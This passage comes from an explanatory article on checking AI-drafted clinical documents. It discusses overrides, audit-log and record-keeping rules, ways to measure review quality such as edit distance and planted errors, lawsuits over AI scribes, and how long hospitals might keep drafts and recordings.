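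Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors reject good advice. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a 2019 JAMA article in which the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price and colleagues argued that, because the law protects doctors who give standard care, it encourages them to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Patients then don't benefit when an AI correctly recommends an unusual treatment. Liability seems to push doctors toward whichever choice looks more cautious or conventional. That meant following the AI on the thyroid nodule, but it may mean ignoring the AI when it recommends an unusual drug.

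Punishing doctors for overrides would be a poor remedy, since it would discourage the 40 good ones as well as the 100 bad ones. A second opinion is more selective. Suppose a colleague who hasn't seen the case reviews all 140 overrides in the example, and supports 36 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. The number of wrong decisions falls to 34, which is better than accepting every output or letting the first doctor decide alone. This requires 140 extra reviews, so a hospital would want to reserve it for decisions that could seriously hurt someone and can wait an hour.

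The hospital should also tell doctors how their overrides turned out. A doctor can then change her habits if most of her overrides were mistakes, or use the results as evidence that the tool needs fixing if most were right. The Right to Override Act could hinder this feedback. It would let employers review the AI's performance but require a policy against sharing override data on an identifiable professional, except to inform patients or in legal cases. This would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how often they override the AI. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", so a hospital might also hesitate to let a senior colleague see that a doctor keeps dismissing correct warnings.

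## What records can prove about a review

Suppose the furosemide summary goes out with the wrong dose and the patient ends up back in hospital. An auditor asks whether anybody checked it, and the hospital produces the signed summary and a line from the audit log with the junior doctor's name, the time and the word "accepted". How good that evidence is depends on which of four things the auditor wants to know:

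1. Did AI write the text? A label on the document or an entry in the software's log can settle this, as long as the label survives when somebody copies the text. The Department of Veterans Affairs had no such labels, so it couldn't have found the notes its chat tools had helped to write.
2. Did a person review it? A signature or log entry shows that someone using the doctor's account opened the draft and accepted it.
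3. Was the review adequate? The time she spent, the changes she made and the sources she opened are clues. How often she catches errors that somebody else already knows about is a better measure.
4. Was the final text true? Only a comparison with something outside the text can answer this, such as the prescription, a recording of the visit or the patient herself.

A junior doctor could read every line of an AI-generated draft carefully and still miss a changed dose, or she could sign a correct draft without reading it. Record-keeping law mostly deals with who opened or signed a document, so a hospital can obey all of it and still have little idea whether its reviews are any good.

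### What the law requires hospitals to keep

The main American rule on logs comes from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The federal regulation *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* (eCFR) requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have a way to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient information. They must also give each user a unique name or number and protect records from improper alteration.

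The rule is about security and doesn't list the events a log must contain. A hospital could plausibly comply with a log that records that the junior doctor opened the patient's chart at 14:02 but doesn't record that she was looking at an AI draft.

HIPAA also requires organizations to keep some records for six years. In the text on eCFR, this requirement covers written security policies and any action or assessment that the security rule requires an organization to document. The text doesn't mention AI drafts or plainly require organizations to keep every line of an audit log for six years.

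Signatures matter more to Medicare because it uses them to decide whether to pay. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a clinician who signs a note affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided". LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that a July 2025 update clarified that a clinician also has to sign records transcribed by AI. Records show less about the scribe, whether human or software, because CMS doesn't require a scribe to sign. An earlier version of its advice, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), told doctors they didn't need to document who had transcribed an entry.

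A doctor who forgets to sign a note can often send an attestation later. CMS gives the biller 20 days to respond to a request for one and usually accepts it regardless of its date, unless a rule required the signature before a particular event, such as the start of therapy. In CMS's optional wording, the doctor attests that the entry "accurately reflects signatures/notations that I made". That wording is a poor fit for a note that software drafted and the doctor may not have changed.

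CMS also wants any later correction to be permanently marked, with its date and author identifiable. However, it calls this a best practice and tells its contractors not to refuse payment solely because a record doesn't follow it.

The FDA has a stricter rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, but it applies to records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug company's trial data. Systems that hold those records need time-stamped audit trails of every entry, change and deletion, and a change may not hide what was there before. A signed electronic record must show what the signature means, such as authorship or review. Hospitals could usefully adopt that practice. A discharge summary written for ordinary care falls outside Part 11. A note that an AI scribe drafts for a drug trial could fall within it, although it's debatable whether the draft is a "record" before anyone accepts it.

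The EU AI Act comes closest to a logging rule designed for AI. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the product after sale. But *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly requires only remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that recognize faces, to log who verified a result. Under that article, a tool that recommends heart drugs doesn't have to record who approved a recommendation.

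The EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the hospital. Both duties cover only logs "under their control", so a hospital whose logs are on the vendor's servers may have nothing to keep. Six months is short for medicine, since a patient may not learn about a missed diagnosis for years, but the Act requires longer retention where a system's purpose calls for it. Like the Act's oversight rules, these duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The amendments that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

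None of these rules clearly requires a hospital to keep the unedited AI draft of an ordinary clinical document. If the software overwrites the draft as the doctor edits, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the 80 mg came from the model or from her.

### A record of one output

No law or standard sets out everything an auditor would need. The record below is a synthesis of the legal duties above and of what researchers have found in real logs, filled in with invented details for the furosemide summary:

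| Field | Furosemide summary | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Summary tool, version 4.2 | Which other summaries the same version wrote |
| Prompt template | Discharge template 7 | Whether the instructions told the model to prefer the latest dose |
| Source material | Day-two note used, day-five note in the chart but not used | How the error arose |
| Draft | "Furosemide 80 mg daily" | That the software made the error |
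| Reviewer and role | Junior doctor on the discharging team | Whether she was qualified and knew the patient |
| Times opened and decided | 14:02:10 and 14:03:05 | Whether she had time to read it |
| Decision and reason | Accepted with edits, no reason given | What she thought of the draft |
| Changes made | Corrected a misspelled street name | What she noticed |
| Final text | "Furosemide 80 mg daily" | What the family doctor and patient received |
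| Later correction | Two days later, a pharmacist rang and the ward sent out 40 mg | Who found the error, and how late |

The list of source material is probably the most useful field for preventing a repeat. Here it shows that the day-five note existed but the software didn't use it, so the fault may lie in how the software selects notes. If the main record system keeps old versions, the hospital can list document numbers and versions instead of storing another copy of every note.

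A record that gives the reviewer's name and role should also include some evidence that she had the authority to reject the output. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns in its advice on the EU rules that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It wants companies to show who the reviewer is, what she can decide, what should prompt her to intervene and where she reports problems.

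The reason for a decision is the hardest field to fill. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, users could rate each of an AI assistant's 815 replies, but they rated only 47, and for 21 of those they chose no reason from the menu. They were much more willing to explain negative ratings than positive ones, since 13 of the 18 written comments came with a negative rating. The most common complaint was that the reply left something out. An optional feedback box will therefore collect a few useful complaints but almost no information about why people accepted the other replies.

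### What the logs measure

The New York study *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), by Soumik Mandal and colleagues, used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the software drafted a reply to each of more than 55,000 patient messages, and staff could click "Start with Draft", begin with an empty page or use their normal reply window.

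Staff started with the AI draft in 19.4% of cases, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the prompts. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 6.76% less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch, even though they took slightly more steps on the screen. Staff chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for the easier messages.

These logs are good evidence of which button someone pressed. They can't show whether a doctor who started from a blank page had first read the draft and borrowed from it, or whether a doctor who used the draft noticed its mistakes. A draft can also go unused without anyone rejecting it. The software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, many of which presumably needed no answer. A hospital that counted all of those drafts as rejections would overstate how often its staff rejected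 the software's output.

Researchers often try to learn more from edit distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text. Dividing it by the length of the draft gives the share changed:

Share changed = words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the draft

Correcting a dose from 80 to 40 in a 400-word summary changes one word, or 0.25% of the text. Rewriting a 40-word closing paragraph to sound friendlier changes 10%. The share of words changed is therefore 40 times as large for the friendlier ending as for the dose correction.

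*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 notes, or about nine edits per note. Those totals don't show how many edits fixed an error. Edit distance also varies by specialty. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median family practice note had 8.3% of its words changed, compared with 34.4% in ear, nose and throat clinics. The scribe may have been worse at that specialty, or the doctors there may prefer a different format. The vendor supplied edit distance for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so a hospital that relied on the vendor would have had no edit distance for the other 87%.

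A log that records only whether a draft was used doesn't show whether staff sent it as written. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which staff used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. A hospital could honestly publish either number as its acceptance rate.

Changes in revision rates over time are also hard to interpret. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* used logs from Taiwanese hospitals where AI drafted the notes that nurses hand to the next shift. Between October and December 2024, the share of drafts that nurses revised at one hospital rose from about 51% to 62% on the day shift and fell from 80% to about 60% on the night shift. The night-shift rate could have fallen because the drafts suited that shift better by December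 or because the nurses were reading them less closely.

Viewing time is how long a draft or message stays open on the screen. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) studied 122 physicians in San Diego and found that access to AI drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies, and no change in the time spent replying. The physicians may have spent the extra reading time checking carefully, but they also had more text to read. The log will also show a long viewing time if a doctor answers the phone with a draft open, while a doctor who has just discharged the patient may need only a moment to see that the dose is wrong.

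Very short times are more informative. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds. A doctor who opens and signs it in four seconds hasn't read it, just as Cigna's doctors can't have studied a claim in 1.2 seconds. The 55 seconds in the furosemide record suggest that she skimmed. Logs are therefore much better at disproving a review than at proving one. They would become less useful if managers set a minimum time, because doctors could leave the window open while doing something else.

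### Two clinics with the same log

Two invented clinics each review 1,000 drafts and reject 50:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Drafts that were wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 50 (100%) | 50 (25%) |
| Wrong drafts released | 0 | 150 |
| Share of released documents that were wrong | 0% | 16% |

The log contains only the top row, so both clinics can report that a person reviewed every output and rejected 5% of them, even though Clinic B's patients are getting 150 wrong documents. The two clinics' viewing times could match too.

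An independent auditor could quickly tell the clinics apart by re-reading a random sample of the 950 documents that each released. At Clinic B, a sample of 100 would contain about 16 wrong documents, and a sample of 20 would have a 97% chance of containing at least one. Clinic A's sample would contain none. But 100 documents without errors are also compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, so the auditor would have to read more before judging Clinic A favorably.

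The sample has to be random, and the auditor needs the source material as well as the final text. Because omissions are easy to miss, she would do better to list what the document should contain, using the recording or chart, before she reads the document itself. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, 100 documents would take seven and a half hours, compared with 75 hours for all 1,000 drafts.

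Planted errors give a different kind of answer, because the auditor knows how many there are. Suppose she adds 20 to each clinic's drafts, and the software stops any that the reviewers miss. Clinic A's reviewers catch all 20, and Clinic B's catch five. The log then becomes much more useful, because she can estimate how many of the clinic's own drafts were wrong:

Wrong drafts ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

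For Clinic B, this is 50 ÷ 0.25 = 200, which is correct. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Catching five of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 9% to 49%, so the number of wrong drafts could be from about 100 to nearly 600. The method also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, but an auditor in a hurry will tend to plant obvious ones.

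A hospital probably needs both re-reading and planted errors. Re-reading finds the errors that reach patients, including kinds nobody thought to plant. Planting errors shows whether the main problem is the reviewers or the drafts.

### When a signed note may be false

A proposed class action in San Diego claims that Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded patients and falsely documented in their notes that they had consented, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). Jose Saucedo, the patient who sued, had an appointment at a Sharp clinic in July 2025. Sharp had started using the Abridge AI scribe that April. Saucedo learned of the recording when he read his own notes, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, from Becker's.

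California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. The suit against Sharp cites damages of $5,000 per violation, and Sharp has declined to comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. The allegations are unproven. In April 2026, patients sued two more California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, over the same scribe, TechTarget reports. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, written after that filing, described the Sharp case as still open.

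If the allegation is true, the clinicians' signatures proved very little, because the notes they signed contained a false sentence about consent that the patients could have corrected. The prompt template and the draft in the model record would show a court whether the software supplied the sentence or a clinician typed it. The recording Saucedo objects to could be the best evidence of whether anybody asked his permission, if it captured the start of the visit.

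Billing raises a similar problem because Medicare payments depend partly on the contents of the note. Federal authorities don't appear to have brought a fraud case over notes written by generative AI, but they have brought a similar case over older software. Physicians Practice (2025) describes the case against Vohra, a wound-care company that settled. The government alleged that Vohra programmed its record system to insert phrases such as "with clean surgical technique", which looked like the doctor's own observations, and that the system didn't offer the cheaper, non-surgical procedure as an option.

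A language model could make false records of examinations harder to find. An auditor can search for pre-written sentences because they repeat word for word from patient to patient, but a model can vary the wording slightly each time it describes an examination that never took place.

An audit that compares AI-generated billing codes with the clinical documentation should catch a code that the documentation doesn't support, but it can miss a false entry in the documentation itself. Hospitals are usually advised to run such audits, and Proskauer, a law firm, recommends doing so periodically. If an AI scribe adds an invented physical examination to the note of a telephone call, the code for the examination will match the note. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the note with the recording or ask the patient.

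Records need dates on later changes, as a $556 million settlement by Kaiser Permanente affiliates shows, though the case did not involve AI. Medicare pays private plans more for sicker patients. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the Justice Department said that the affiliates had added nearly 500,000 diagnoses to records through addenda, producing about $1 billion in unsupported payments. If a hospital keeps only the latest version of a note, no one can tell from it whether a later change was an honest correction or was made to increase payment.

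Records can also be fake from the start. The Justice Department's 2025 healthcare fraud operation targeted fraud that used AI-generated consent, according to Medical Economics' *False Claims Act recoveries hit a record $6.8 billion in 2025* (2026). A recording of someone's agreement is therefore better evidence when a hospital can show which device made it and when.

### The case against keeping everything

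The AMA, which wants vendors to share liability for AI's mistakes, has argued in court that patients and lawyers shouldn't get the recordings and transcripts behind a note. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes the case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, from Washington state. A patient asked for the AI scribe's recording of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. The clinic refused. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge agreed that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was exempt from the state's law on access to health records.

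In a brief supporting the clinic, the AMA and two Washington groups compared the recording to dictation or handwritten jottings, which doctors have long been free to discard. They said that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment. That is a fair description of the final note, but it is also a reason to keep the draft, because the differences between the draft and the final note are some of the only evidence of how the doctor used that judgment. The ruling concerned a patient's right to a copy under one state's law. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere or settle whether a patient who sues for malpractice could obtain the recording from the defendant.

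Doctors have good reason to worry about how lawyers would use the rest of the record. A log showing that a doctor signed a draft after four seconds would look awful to a jury, even if the draft was correct and something else harmed the patient. It could be worse in a billing case, because the False Claims Act, the main federal law against overcharging the government, covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies.

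But deleting the record doesn't protect a careful doctor. If the furosemide draft is gone, the signed summary shows 80 mg under her name alone. She can't prove that the software made the mistake, and the vendor has no reason to admit it. The AMA's position on recordings is therefore hard to reconcile with its position on liability. One possible compromise would let hospitals use review logs freely for quality checks but limit their use in court. Washington's law already exempts material compiled solely for quality assurance or peer review from a patient's right of access, and a similar exemption could cover planted-error results. An exemption that hid the draft from an injured patient would be much harder to defend.

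Privacy is a better argument against keeping everything, at least for audio. A recording can include a patient's account of abuse, a relative's illness or a remark the doctor sensibly left out of the note. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that both patients and practitioners have concerns about AI recording in mental health care. Retention can also tempt vendors to find other uses for the data. Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* reports on a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital, in which patients allege that Abridge took recordings offsite and used them to improve its products. O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026) covers another suit, in which the plaintiffs argue that healthcare providers' use of AI breaks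 Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. If they succeed, a large archive of recordings would document many violations.

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep drafts and audio. A 400-word draft takes up about three kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Audio of a 20-minute visit takes roughly five megabytes. At that rate, the 30 million encounters that Microsoft's scribe handles in a quarter would need about 150 terabytes, which is modest for a company of that size. Securing the recordings and answering requests for them would probably cost more than the disks.

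Old drafts left in the chart can also do harm. A reader may mistake one for a signed document, and an AI tool that summarizes the chart may process it as one. The hospital should keep drafts in a separate audit store that clinicians and summary tools don't search.

Text and audio carry such different privacy risks that one retention period for both makes little sense. A hospital could keep the draft, the final text and the log for as long as it keeps the signed document, since most of their content is already in the chart. It could delete audio after perhaps 60 days, which leaves time to re-read a random sample and for patients to report mistakes in their notes. It would keep a recording longer if a patient disputed the note or a lawsuit looked likely, because destroying evidence then can bring separate penalties. Patients should know the deadline, since they may want to request the recording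 before it is deleted, though under the Washington ruling the hospital could still refuse.
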